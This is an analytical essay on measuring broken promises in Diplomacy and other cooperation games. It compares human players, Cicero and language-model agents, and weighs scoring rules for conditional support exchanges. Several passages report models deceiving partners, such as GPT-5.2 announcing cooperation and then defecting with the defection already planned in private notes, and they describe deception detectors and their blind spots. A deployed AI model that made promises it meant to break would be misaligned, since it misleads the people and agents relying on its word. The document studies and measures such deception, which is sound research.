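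A single label fits an offer like France's poorly. The request for support can't be true or false, so the label presumably applies to the promise, but the definition doesn't cover conditional promises. Some players seem to have chosen labels according to the impression they wanted to give. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a message from the 2020 games that its sender marked as a lie: "I can move on Picardy, but only if you move on Belgium." Taken literally, "only if" doesn't commit the sender to moving, but the sender presumably knew that the other player would read the message as an offer.

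### Whether the sender gave the promised order

To compare players' messages with their orders, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) translated the messages into abstract meaning representation (AMR), a format that sets out who is to do what. Annotators first did this by hand for 8,878 passages, from single words to several sentences. About half (4,412) contained no plan for a move, and only 598 gave full details of one. Another 3,306 left out at least one detail, such as a unit's type, location or nationality. The remaining 562 agreed to something without specifying what, like England's "Agreed".

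The researchers then trained a language model to produce the same format. Its output scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the human annotation, up from 22.8 before the model had learned from any Diplomacy messages.

A player who agrees to someone else's proposal is as committed as one who makes the promise outright. If *a* is an action that a player has committed to in a message, and *A* is the set of orders that the player finally submits, then:

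*BC*(*a*, *A*) = 1 if *a* ∉ *A*, and 0 if *a* ∈ *A*

A result of 1 means a broken commitment. For France, *a* is A Bel S English F Nth–Hol and *A* is the full list of French orders. The formula doesn't include England's orders, so this is own-order scoring. It doesn't include France's intentions either. Wongkamjan and colleagues give an example in which Germany agrees to move to Sweden but moves to Denmark to defend itself against France, without telling England. They count this as deception even if Germany didn't mean to deceive, because England may have acted on what Germany told it.

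The AMR vocabulary includes a marker for conditions, so an annotator could record that France's support depends on England's, but the formula has no term for it. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't discuss how to judge conditional promises in general, but one of the errors they describe involves a conditional reply. Turkey offers to cooperate if Italy retreats from Serbia into Budapest, and Italy answers, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." The parser turned this into a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector flagged Italy for not going there. Even with a perfect parser, there might never have been an order to compare with the promise, because Italy could retreat only if its unit was dislodged first.

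Short replies also cause errors. The parser sometimes output a made-up move when a player wrote only "Sure" or "Yes, I agree". The detector also reads only one message back, so if England asked a question about Munich before writing "Agreed", the detector could fail to identify what England had agreed to.

### People and Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues applied the formula to 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. The players knew they would face a computer, and they had ten minutes to negotiate before each set of moves. Cicero won 20 of the games.

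| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

These percentages are shares of all messages, including greetings and questions. Most messages contain no promise, so the figures don't mean that people kept 98 or 99 per cent of their promises.

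The detector also makes many mistakes. It flagged 39 of 4,792 sampled messages. Experts agreed with 20 of those flags, and the detector missed 8 other messages that the experts picked out. People broke commitments to other people about twice as often as Cicero did, but the study doesn't report the detector's accuracy separately for people and for Cicero. If people's messages are harder to parse, some of that difference may come from the parser.

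Measures of intent and performance can give opposite results. People in these games marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5 per cent) and 45 of their messages to one another (about 2 per cent), yet the detector found slightly more broken commitments between people. Recipients suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages and 7.1 per cent of those from other people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments.

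Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured persuasion. They recorded each player's planned orders before negotiations began, and counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient hadn't already planned the suggested action but ended up ordering it. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero's suggestions to people.

This second measure covers the half of the exchange that the first omits. If France's offer leads England to order a support it hadn't planned, France has persuaded England. If France also withholds its own support, it has broken a commitment. Together, the two results would identify a one-sided break, but the study reports them separately.

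### Asking language models to judge

Duffy and colleagues used two copies of GPT-4o instead of a parser and a formula. The first copy sorted promises made by the model playing France into four types: defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (a coordinated attack) and support. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept only the one it was most confident about for the second copy to check.

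They did this for eight games with each of four models. The table gives the share of each type of promise that the second copy judged broken.

| Type of promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| Offence | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Defence | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Neutrality | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |

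Across all types, the average betrayal rate ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi-K2. These are shares of promises, so they can't be compared directly with the 2024 study's shares of messages.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood strategic cost and broke the promises that would have limited them most. A simpler explanation may be that a model keeps a promise of neutrality unless it orders an attack, but has to write one particular order to keep a promise of support. Some of the missing supports may have been invalid orders, and some promises may have had conditions that the other player didn't meet.

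The first judge had to label each promise "conditional", "specific" or "general", where a conditional promise depended on the recipient taking some action. The categories overlap, since France's offer names exact units and also depends on England. The labels could still have helped show how many of the broken support promises resembled France's, but the published results don't break down betrayal rates by label.

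The instructions for the second judge, GPT-4o, don't mention conditions. The judge must decide whether the sender kept each promise "based on the sender's subsequent actions", and the instructions list "not providing promised support" as a way to break one. It must also consider whether the sender was under severe pressure. GPT-4o might apply the "if" in a promise and count France's promise as kept because England gave no support, but it would need England's orders for that, and the instructions refer only to the sender's actions. When neither side gives support, the judge could therefore count the promise as broken in one game and kept in another.

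The first judge keeps only the promise it is most confident in, which can also exclude a support offer. If France offers to exchange supports and also writes "I won't enter the Channel", the judge may well be more confident in the plainer sentence, and the offer then never reaches the second judge. England's side of the exchange doesn't reach the second judge either, because the researchers tracked only the model playing France.

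The second judge also checks only the next set of orders. In the game where Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy withdraw two armies in autumn 1906, Italy did everything France had asked, but France invaded in spring 1908. Duffy and colleagues describe this betrayal in a case study, but their judge would have missed it. It might also have reported a betrayal in 1906 if France had planned its promised move to Tuscany for the following spring.

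To test reliability, the researchers gave 50 messages to three copies of GPT-4o with different settings for randomness. The copies agreed 84 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.5, which is usually considered moderate. Together the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68 per cent agreement:

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

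The agreement among the three copies of GPT-4o shows only that the model is fairly consistent with itself, though Duffy and colleagues take it as validation of their method. Agreement would stay high even if all three copies misread conditional promises in the same way. A comparison with human judges would have been a better test.

The four models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The version Duffy and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 reports the same betrayal rates.

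### How tempting a betrayal would be

In 2025, Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to warn players about deceptive offers before they acted on them. Their system, CTRL-D, turns a message into two paired actions, the one the sender wants from the recipient and the one the sender promises in return. For France's offer, the pair would be England's support into Munich and France's support into Holland. None of the other measures keeps the two halves of the offer together.

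CTRL-D then estimates what each player stands to gain or lose, using the part of Cicero that predicts how well a player will do after a given set of orders. It calculates three values, which Wongkamjan and colleagues call bait, switch and edge. In the formulas below, *s* means giving support and *w* means withholding it, with England's choice first and France's second. *u*<sub>E</sub> and *u*<sub>F</sub> are England's and France's payoffs. The numbers come from the two invented games used earlier and assume that England had planned to withhold support before it received the offer.

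| Value | Formula | If withholding always pays | If betrayal has a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | *u*<sub>E</sub>(*s*, *s*) − *u*<sub>E</sub>(*w*, *s*) | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Switch | *u*<sub>E</sub>(*s*, *s*) − *u*<sub>E</sub>(*s*, *w*) | 2 − (−1) = 3 | 2 − (−1) = 3 |
| Edge | *u*<sub>F</sub>(*s*, *w*) − *u*<sub>F</sub>(*w*, *w*) | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Switch is what England loses if it gives support and France doesn't. Edge is what France gains by getting England's support while giving none. Both are high when withholding support is always the better choice, as expected for a risky offer.

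Bait is supposed to measure how attractive the offer looks to England, so a value of −1 is surprising when England would get 2 from the exchange and 0 without it. The result is negative because the formula treats France's support as fixed whatever England does, and England would do even better by taking that support without giving any in return.

That assumption makes sense if England is deciding whether to cheat after saying "Agreed", since France can't react in time. It makes less sense if England is still deciding whether to accept, because France would be unlikely to support a partner who had refused. The natural comparison is then *u*<sub>E</sub>(*s*, *s*) − *u*<sub>E</sub>(*w*, *w*), which is 2 in both games. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't discuss this distinction.

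A small neural network combines the three values with a numerical representation of the message's wording and classifies the offer as deceptive or not. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from the 2020 games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, and missed the other 61 lies. In 41 of those, it had found no proposal to evaluate. A small Llama 3.1 model flagged nearly half of the messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

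CTRL-D's only false alarm was a reciprocal offer. Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre "if you promise to keep your baltic fleet focused on defending Sweden". The condition is explicitly Russia's promise rather than Russia's order, as in an exchange of promises. Germany did what it had offered to do even though it could have gained by betraying Russia, so the temptation to cheat was misleading evidence of what it might do.

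### A real offer to exchange supports

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on games from data Meta supplied, which had no labels from the senders. Human reviewers compared the commitment in each flagged message with the sender's final orders, and confirmed about 73 per cent of CTRL-D's warnings.

One of these messages closely resembles France's offer. Austria wrote, "I'll support you into Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria from Serbia." The study classifies this as a lie because Austria didn't give the support into Kiel. It doesn't report whether the other player accepted the exchange or gave support in return. The reviewers could have found out from both players' orders, but their test didn't require it. The example could therefore be a one-sided break, a mutual failure, or an offer the other player turned down.

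In another message that the study classifies as a lie, Russia told Austria that if Austria left Serbia, Russia would "then" move its own units back to Ukraine and Sevastopol. Russia wanted Austria to go first. If Austria stayed in Serbia, Russia had no reason to withdraw, and leaving its units in place would be consistent with the offer. The study doesn't report what Austria did.

### If France and England both withhold support

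Suppose England answers France's offer with "Agreed" and the software interprets both messages correctly. The table shows whom each measure would count as a betrayer based on what happened next.

| Measure | Only England gives support | Only France gives support | Neither gives support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders' own labels | Anyone who was lying when they wrote | Anyone who was lying when they wrote | Anyone who was lying when they wrote |
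| Broken-commitment formula | France | England | France and England |
| GPT-4o judges, tracking France | Probably France | Nobody | France or nobody |
| CTRL-D | Same assessment of the offer | Same assessment of the offer | Same assessment of the offer |

The senders' labels can't show that either player failed to follow through, but they can distinguish two liars from two players who changed their minds. On Velleman's account, that difference determines whether France and England ever shared an intention. CTRL-D finishes before the players reveal their orders, so the outcome doesn't affect its result.

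Only the broken-commitment formula reliably counts two breaches when both players fail to give support, which is correct for a joint exchange. But it would also count France as having broken its commitment if France had written "If you support me, I'll support you" and England had never agreed to anything. Wongkamjan and colleagues took the idea of a broken commitment from Kramár and colleagues, whose agents could break a contract only after both players had accepted it. The 2024 formula still compares a player's commitment with that player's own orders, but it doesn't require the other player to have accepted.

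## How often are promises kept when both sides act at once?

To measure betrayal in Diplomacy, researchers must work out what a player promised and then find the matching order. Both steps are much easier in a game with only two choices. In experiments with such games, players have kept anywhere from almost none to almost all of their promises, so the details of each experiment matter more than any single rate.

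### Split or steal

At the end of each episode of the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants discussed a pot of money face to face, then secretly chose to "split" or "steal". If both split, each took half. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. The pots averaged over $20,000, according to van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*

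With a pot of $20,000, a contestant whose opponent splits gets $10,000 by splitting and $20,000 by stealing. If the opponent steals, the contestant gets nothing either way. The incentive to betray is slightly weaker than in the Diplomacy game where withholding support is always better, because there France also loses the use of an army when it supports a partner who doesn't return the support.

In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) studied what contestants said before they chose. They classified each statement as explicit or implicit and as conditional or unconditional, rather than only as a promise or not. The table gives invented Diplomacy messages of each kind.

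| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | "I'll support you into Holland." | "I'll support you into Holland if you support me into Munich." |
| **Implicit** | "You needn't worry about Holland." | "France looks after players who help it." |

Contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to split. Turmunkh and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of lying, which many people feel even when they are about to betray someone. A contestant who plans to steal will therefore prefer a "malleable" statement, one they can later interpret as true.

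Suppose a contestant has decided to steal and thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to split. "I'll split" is certain to be false. On the truth-table reading, "I'll split if you split" is false only if the other contestant splits, so there is a 40 per cent chance that it isn't false. But if the other contestant does split and loses the money, the speaker can't use the condition as a defence. An implicit statement such as "I'm not a greedy person" is easier to defend in either case.

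France's offer to England is explicit but conditional, and the condition is probably a weaker sign of betrayal than an "if" was on the television show. "I'll split" is a complete offer on the show because both contestants know what the other wants. In Diplomacy, England can't know which support France wants in return until France names it, so an honest France has a practical reason to mention the condition. Vagueness may be a better sign of betrayal, as when a player writes "Let's support each other" and then avoids naming any units.

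The television results also don't show that a plainer promise would have made anyone more honest. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* describes an experiment in which one player had to decide whether to trust another. Players who made promises were more trustworthy than those who didn't, even when the experimenters never delivered their messages. But average cooperation didn't fall when the experimenters banned promises from the messages. Cooperative people were just more likely to make promises. By the same reasoning, France might learn something from England's choice of words, but would gain little by pressing England to replace "I will if you will" with "I will".

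England's "Agreed" is also a promise France asked for. Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, found that people trusted promises they had requested more than volunteered ones, although those who made the requested promises were no more trustworthy. France may therefore put too much faith in the reply. Ederer and Stremitzer studied promises on both sides and found that people didn't reward a partner for explicitly promising something in return, but did punish one who explicitly refused. England's acceptance doesn't necessarily make France more likely to perform, even if it creates France's obligation, as a philosopher may think.

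### Language models with assigned promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on six games, each played once in groups of three to five. Players split a restaurant bill, paid into a common fund, fished from a shared lake, decided who would volunteer for an unpleasant job, chose whether to visit a bar that might be crowded, or worked on a project whose reward depended on the least effort anyone made.

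The researchers assigned each model a promise instead of letting it write its own. They could therefore go through every possible combination of promises and give every model the same choices. In the prompt, they explained the game, told the model to maximise its payout, and stated what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had. The model then chose its action privately. They ran each scenario five times and used the most common answer.

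On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2 per cent. The other seven ranged from 54 to 67 per cent.

These figures include departures that few people would call a betrayal. In the bar game, a visitor gets $10 if fewer than half the group goes and loses $5 otherwise, while anyone who stays home gets nothing. If all five players announce that they will go, a model that stays home breaks its word but avoids the loss and leaves nobody else worse off. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted departures by their effects, assuming that the others did as they had announced. The table shows how often models made each kind of departure when the game allowed it.

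| Effect of breaking the announcement | Rate |
|---|---|
| Model gains, group loses nothing | 72.9% |
| Model gains, group loses | 38.4% |
| Model gains nothing, group gains | 27.7% |
| Model gains nothing, group gains nothing | 19.3% |

Withholding promised support while the partner gives it belongs in the second row, because it raises one player's payoff but lowers the total. The 38.4 per cent is therefore a better comparison for Diplomacy than the headline figure. It is still well below the share of support promises that the GPT-4o judge counted as broken in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games. That share was two thirds to three quarters, though invalid orders and misread conditions may have raised it.

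Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But a model that writes its own announcement can choose one it is going to keep. The researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and found that most models usually didn't acknowledge breaking a promise. The models may be careless about promises, or they may be responding naturally to a prompt that mentions an announcement they never made and asks for the highest payout.

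### Language models that choose their own promises

A follow-up experiment removed this difficulty. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each model in turn wrote a private plan and then made a public announcement. After seeing all the announcements, the models chose their actions.

When all five players were copies of the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in the shared project but 61.9 per cent in the volunteering game. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3 per cent in the shared project and 96.7 per cent in the restaurant game. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2 per cent in the fishing game to 98.6 per cent in the bar game. A model's record in one game is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another, and an even poorer guide to its behaviour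 in Diplomacy.

The restaurant game is close to an exchange of supports in which withholding always pays. An expensive dish gives its diner 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Changing from cheap to expensive adds 5 points of enjoyment and 6 to the bill, but the diner pays only a fifth of that increase:

5 − 6/5 = 3.8

Everyone therefore does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. But if all five do so, each ends up with 10 − 8 = 2, when they could have had 5 − 2 = 3.

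GPT-5.2 and Llama players broke their announcements at almost the same rate in this game, 96.7 and 98.4 per cent. The GPT-5.2 players generally promised to cooperate by announcing the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. The Llama players announced the expensive dish but cooperated by ordering the cheap one, and averaged 2.99. A checker that reported only the share of broken announcements would rate the two groups as about equally treacherous. In Diplomacy, the Llama players' behaviour would be like France refusing England's request and then supporting England anyway.

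Most of the broken announcements were also planned. In the games with the highest rates, the private plan already described the later action more than 90 per cent of the time. Aumann's criticism of cheap talk is strongest in this situation, because the speaker has chosen an action before saying anything. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements were planned. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect what produces a model's choice, and the same caution applies to the private notes in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games.

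When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. If different models play France and England, "Agreed" from one may be much better evidence of a coming support order than the same word from the other.

### When players can see whether the condition was met

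The announcements in these two experiments named an action without attaching a condition. Conditional statements were common in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 37. After each round, the same pair had an 80 per cent chance of playing another.

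Most participants played against GPT-5.2. Depending on their group, they could chat with it before every round, once before the first round, or not at all. Another 54 participants played against other people and could chat before every round. A single chat with GPT-5.2 raised participants' cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent.

In a repeated game, "I'll cooperate if you do" can mean "I'll cooperate now, and after that I'll copy your last move". After the first round, the player can then see whether the condition has been met before moving. In games with a chat before every round, speakers who had stated such a rule cooperated in 98.1 per cent of the 423 cases where they could see that its condition had been met.

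The first round is more like a single phase of Diplomacy, since neither player has seen the other act yet. The next table covers games with one chat at the start. All four rules call for cooperation in the first round.

| Rule stated in the chat | Statements | Followed in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 37 | 100% |
| Cooperate, then copy the other's last move | 268 | 95.9% |
| Cooperate on a condition, with no clear response to defection | 171 | 97.7% |
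| Cooperate until the other defects, then never again | 101 | 88.1% |

Speakers thus kept most conditional rules almost as often before they could check the condition as afterwards. Much of this may have little to do with promises, although it seems encouraging for France and England. GPT-5.2 also opened with cooperation in 98 to 100 per cent of games without chat. The likelihood of further rounds also gave both sides a good reason to cooperate, whereas France may never need England's help again.

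Anwar and Georgalos attribute the kept promises to their human participants, but their breakdown of the chats with GPT-5.2 suggests that the model made most of them. Applying their percentages to the number of chats gives about 960 contributions that offered conditional cooperation, of which people wrote only about 33. The result is therefore mainly evidence about one language model that was already inclined to cooperate.

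Threats were much less reliable. Speakers who threatened to punish a partner who had defected carried out the threat in only 50 per cent of 108 cases. Anwar and Georgalos describe such threats as largely bluff. But they compared each threat with the decision immediately after the chat, so the partner's defection apparently came before the threat. Some speakers may have been warning about the next defection, in which case cooperating once more didn't contradict what they had said.

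The difference between promises and threats still matters for France's offer, because England will usually infer a threat to withhold support. In this experiment, speakers kept their promises to cooperate far more reliably than they carried out their threats. A checker that treated the threats as promises too would record many acts of forgiveness as betrayals.

People playing against other people hardly bargained in this way. Their chat contributions had a median length of two words, and none of the 932 contained an offer of conditional cooperation or a threat. They still cooperated 76 per cent of the time. About a fifth of the contributions proposed cooperation, for which the coding guide's example is "let's both choose A". Like "Let's support each other", that wording is closer to a joint exchange than to a conditional promise, and it is specific enough when both players need to make the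 same choice.

None of these experiments keeps the language model and the game the same and changes only whether the model's promise contains an "if". A researcher could test this by assigning announcements in the restaurant game, telling the model in some runs that it had announced "I'll order the cheap dish", in others "I'll order the cheap dish if you do", and in others that everyone had agreed to order cheaply. If the model ordered the expensive dish more often after the conditional announcement than after the unconditional one, with the other players' announcements held constant, the wording would be affecting its choice. The television study couldn't establish this for people, because the contestants chose their own words.

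## What verdict should each combination of orders receive?

Once England has answered "Agreed", France and England have each promised one support order for the same phase. A checker can read both sets of orders after the players reveal them, but it needs a rule for turning those orders into verdicts. There are four main candidates:

- **Own-order scoring** judges each player on the order that player promised, whatever the other did.
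- **Truth-table scoring** treats each promise as "if you support me, I'll support you", and counts it as kept whenever the other player gave no support.
- **Void-if-unmet scoring** reads the promise in the same way, but leaves it out of the count when the other player gave no support.
- **Exchange-level scoring** judges the two promises as one unit, then names whoever withheld support.

Under each rule, a player gives support by ordering it, even if a German attack then cuts it.

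| Orders | Own-order | Truth-table | Void-if-unmet | Exchange-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both support | Both kept | Both kept | Both kept | Kept |
| Only France supports | France kept, England broke | France kept, England broke | France void, England broke | Failed: England |
| Only England supports | France broke, England kept | France broke, England kept | France broke, England void | Failed: France |
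| Neither supports | Both broke | Both kept | Both void | Failed: France and England |

When only one player gives support, the breaker is the same under all four rules, so the choice of rule hardly matters if the only aim is to catch players who take help and give none. The choice does affect how the loyal partner is scored. If France gives support and England doesn't, own-order scoring gives France credit for keeping its word. Truth-table scoring also gives France a "kept", but would have done so even if France had withheld its support. Void-if-unmet scoring gives France no credit.

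These differences add up over a game. Suppose France agrees to ten exchanges and its partners withhold support in eight of them. If France gives support all ten times, it has broken no promises under any rule, though void-if-unmet scoring counts only two of the ten. If France never gives support, it has broken ten promises out of ten under own-order scoring, two out of two under void-if-unmet scoring, and two out of ten under truth-table scoring. The truth table would therefore make France look 80 per cent reliable even though it never helped anyone.

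### A hundred accepted exchanges

Invented figures show how far apart the published betrayal rates could be. Suppose players accept 100 exchanges, which contain 200 promises. Both players give support in 50 exchanges, only one does in 30, and neither does in 20. In the formulas, *k* is the number of exchanges that both players keep, *s* the number of one-sided breaks, *m* the number of mutual failures, and *n* the total number of exchanges.

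| Scoring rule | Broken or failed | Rate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-order | 70 of 200 promises | 35% | (*s* + 2*m*) / 2*n* |
| Truth-table | 30 of 200 promises | 15% | *s* / 2*n* |
| Void-if-unmet | 30 of 130 promises | 23% | *s* / (2*k* + *s*) |
| Exchange-level | 50 of 100 exchanges, 30 of them one-sided | 50% | (*s* + *m*) / *n* |

Own-order scoring counts one broken promise in each one-sided break and two in each mutual failure, for a total of 30 + 40 = 70. Truth-table scoring counts only the 30 from one-sided breaks but still divides by all 200 promises. Void-if-unmet scoring excludes both promises in each mutual failure and the loyal player's promise in each one-sided break, which leaves 200 − 40 − 30 = 130 promises.

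In the truth-table formula, mutual failures appear only in the denominator, so the rate falls as players ignore more of their agreements. Suppose the same players accept another 100 exchanges and give no support in any of them. The truth-table rate drops from 15 to 7.5 per cent. The void-if-unmet rate stays at 23 per cent, because that formula doesn't contain *m*. The own-order rate rises to 67.5 per cent, which is much closer to what an observer would say had happened.

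Retaliation has an equally odd effect. Suppose that in the original 100 exchanges, the 30 players who gave support and got none had lost patience beforehand and withheld theirs too. There would then be 50 successful exchanges and 50 mutual failures. Both the truth-table rate and the void-if-unmet rate would be zero, although the players would have given 30 fewer supports. A developer who trained agents on either rate would risk rewarding pairs that agree to support each other and then don't.

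Void-if-unmet scoring measures how often a player failed to return support that a partner gave. This kind of rate fits the philosopher David Lewis's 1975 analysis of "if", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In "Usually, if there is fog here, it lifts before noon", the "if" limits the days that "usually" covers, so days without fog count neither for nor against the claim. Similarly, "France usually supports England if England supports France" covers only the exchanges in which England gave support. A player choosing an ally might well want that figure, but it doesn't measure how often France did what it agreed to do.

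It also doesn't show that anyone was responding to a partner's order. In the invented figures, players gave support in 100 of 130 cases (77 per cent) when their partners gave it, and in 30 of 70 (43 per cent) when their partners withheld it. Since nobody saw the other order in time, the gap would presumably come from things both players knew beforehand, such as how they had treated each other in earlier phases.

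The exchange-level rate also doesn't show who defected if a researcher publishes it without the breakdown. *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of apologies and cooperation between language-model agents, describes two trials that such a rate would treat alike because neither ended in mutual cooperation. In one, a Mistral model proposed cooperating in the next round, and then both players defected. In the other, Claude proposed cooperating but defected while its opponent cooperated. The study warns that a lack of mutual cooperation doesn't always mean that the agent being assessed has failed.

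### If neither player gives support

When neither player supports the other, there is a reasonable case that neither broke their promise. Each promised support only in return for support, and neither received any. It also seems irrelevant that France couldn't see England's orders. If someone promises you five dollars to mow the lawn and you don't mow it, they haven't broken the promise by keeping the money, even if they never checked the lawn. Nor has either player exploited the other. With the payoffs used earlier, both get 0, the same as without an agreement, whereas a one-sided break leaves the loyal player with −1.

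In contract law, a condition can fail without anyone being at fault. *Conditional Agreements* gives the example of a building contract under which neither party has to perform until the municipality issues a permit. If the municipality refuses, the builder needn't build, the customer needn't pay, and neither is in breach. France and England could similarly agree in the spring to support each other in the autumn if the German fleet is still in Holland. If the fleet leaves, neither owes the other support.

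But nobody in the building contract promised that there would be a permit. In the exchange of supports, France and England each say they were waiting for something the other had promised, so each player's defence is the other's failure to perform. If both defences succeed, two players can agree to do something, both decide not to, and owe each other no explanation.

The timing also counts against them, since neither player had seen the other's failure when it withheld its own support. Suppose two French players receive the same messages, have the same suspicions and withhold the same support, but one faces an England that kept its word and the other an England that didn't. Under truth-table scoring, the first broke a promise and the second kept one, because of an order that neither had seen.

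A defender of acquittal can answer that the lawn example already allows for this. Whether the five dollars are due depends on the lawn, so luck may decide whether a careless promiser owes anything. That is a good reply if the promise was conditional on the other player's order. But the person with the five dollars can look at the lawn before paying, while France could not see England's order before writing its own, and both players knew this when they agreed. If the agreement was instead an exchange of promises or a joint decision, both players owed support before either wrote an order.

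When both players break an agreement, each may also have been trying to betray the other. If two of Kramár and colleagues' Conditional Deviators have a contract with each other, both may break it, each expecting the other to comply. Either would have been the only one to break it if its partner had been honest. Acquitting both would excuse each attempted betrayal only because the intended victim was also cheating.

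Shi and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their volunteering game. A player who doesn't volunteer gets $1 if somebody else does, but loses $5 if nobody does. If a model announced that it would volunteer and then didn't, and no one else had announced that they would, their method classed the broken announcement as harming both the model and the group. They acknowledge that the motive may still have been to get the $1 by letting someone else volunteer.

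Some supporters of the truth table would blame France for making the offer. The philosopher Frank Jackson accepted that "if A, B" is true whenever A is false, but he thought that a speaker who uses it also signals that B is likely given A. On this view, a French player who always meant to withhold support should not have made the offer, even though it turned out to be true. This explains what is wrong with a planned betrayal, but it doesn't cover a French player who meant the offer and changed its mind an hour later. It also requires the checker to know what France was planning when it wrote the message, which is harder to verify than whether France gave the order.

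On balance, recording two broken promises seems right when the players accepted the exchange. But as the case for acquittal shows, a mutual failure differs from a one-sided break, which leaves one player worse off for trusting the other, so a single betrayal rate shouldn't combine them.

### A warning from Russia

Own-order scoring may seem too strict on a player who had good reason to expect a betrayal. Suppose Russia writes to France, "England told me it's keeping Kiel at home this turn." France believes this and withholds its support. A checker could judge France by the evidence it had when it wrote its orders, instead of by its order alone.

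How much the warning should change France's mind depends on how often Russia would send it falsely. Suppose France thought England was 80 per cent likely to give support, and that Russia would send this message 90 per cent of the time if England planned to withhold. Russia would also like to split the two allies, so suppose it would send the message 30 per cent of the time even if England planned to keep its word. The chance that England will give support, given the warning, is then:

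(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%

In the earlier game where betrayal carries a penalty, France does better by giving support if the chance of English support is above one half, so the warning shouldn't change France's order. If Russia would send a false warning only 5 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 0.04 / 0.22, or about 18 per cent, and France does better by withholding.

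An 18 per cent chance makes the excuse attractive, because a rule of good conduct should hardly require France to help England take Holland when England would very probably give nothing back. But the excuse has to depend on the evidence about England, not on whether France gains by withholding support. In the version of the game where France always gains by withholding it, France would have a good selfish reason to break its promise however trustworthy England was.

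Even with that limit, changing the verdict would cause trouble. Russia could write to both France and England, warning each that the other will cheat. If both believe Russia and withhold support, each has an excuse, and the checker finds no breach even though both had meant to keep the agreement before the letters arrived. If only France believes the warning, England may give its support and get none in return, and the checker would still find that France broke no promise.

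France could also have been more honest and told England that the deal was off. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between several agents, defines "agreement abandonment" as a final action that violates an agent's public commitment without an earlier public warning, retraction or renegotiation. Under that definition, France's private suspicion of England is no defence. This seems fair, because by staying silent France keeps the chance of getting English support without giving any in return. If Russia was lying, France benefits from its own mistake while England is harmed by it.

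The hard case is a warning that arrives too late for France to say anything to England, such as one sent in the last round of negotiation in Duffy and colleagues' games. France would have to either break its word silently or support a partner it now distrusted. If it withheld the promised support, a checker should still record that, but should include the warning in the record.

Duffy and colleagues' judge first decides whether the sender kept the promise, then labels any breach as under pressure (meaning an immediate threat to the player's survival), opportunistic, strategic or chaotic. None of these labels clearly covers a player who withheld support because they expected their partner to do the same, so a checker for reciprocal offers would need a fifth label.

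### What private reasoning can and can't show

With language models, researchers may have more to go on than messages and orders, such as the private summaries in Duffy and colleagues' games and the reasoning that came with each set of orders. Suppose neither France nor England gave support. France's notes might contain any of these:

- "England will support me into Munich, so I can use Belgium elsewhere."
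- "Russia says England won't help, so I'm not wasting Belgium on Holland."
- "Support England into Holland as agreed", followed by an order that the game engine rejects.
- A plan for Belgium that doesn't mention England or the agreement.

The first note describes an attempted one-sided break and the second a loss of trust. The third suggests a mistake. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that a broken commitment can be an honest mistake, but that a player who says "typed in their order wrong, sorry!" may be lying to cover up a betrayal. Reasoning written before the orders are public is better evidence than an apology afterwards. The fourth note doesn't show the motive, since the model may have forgotten its promise or just not mentioned it.

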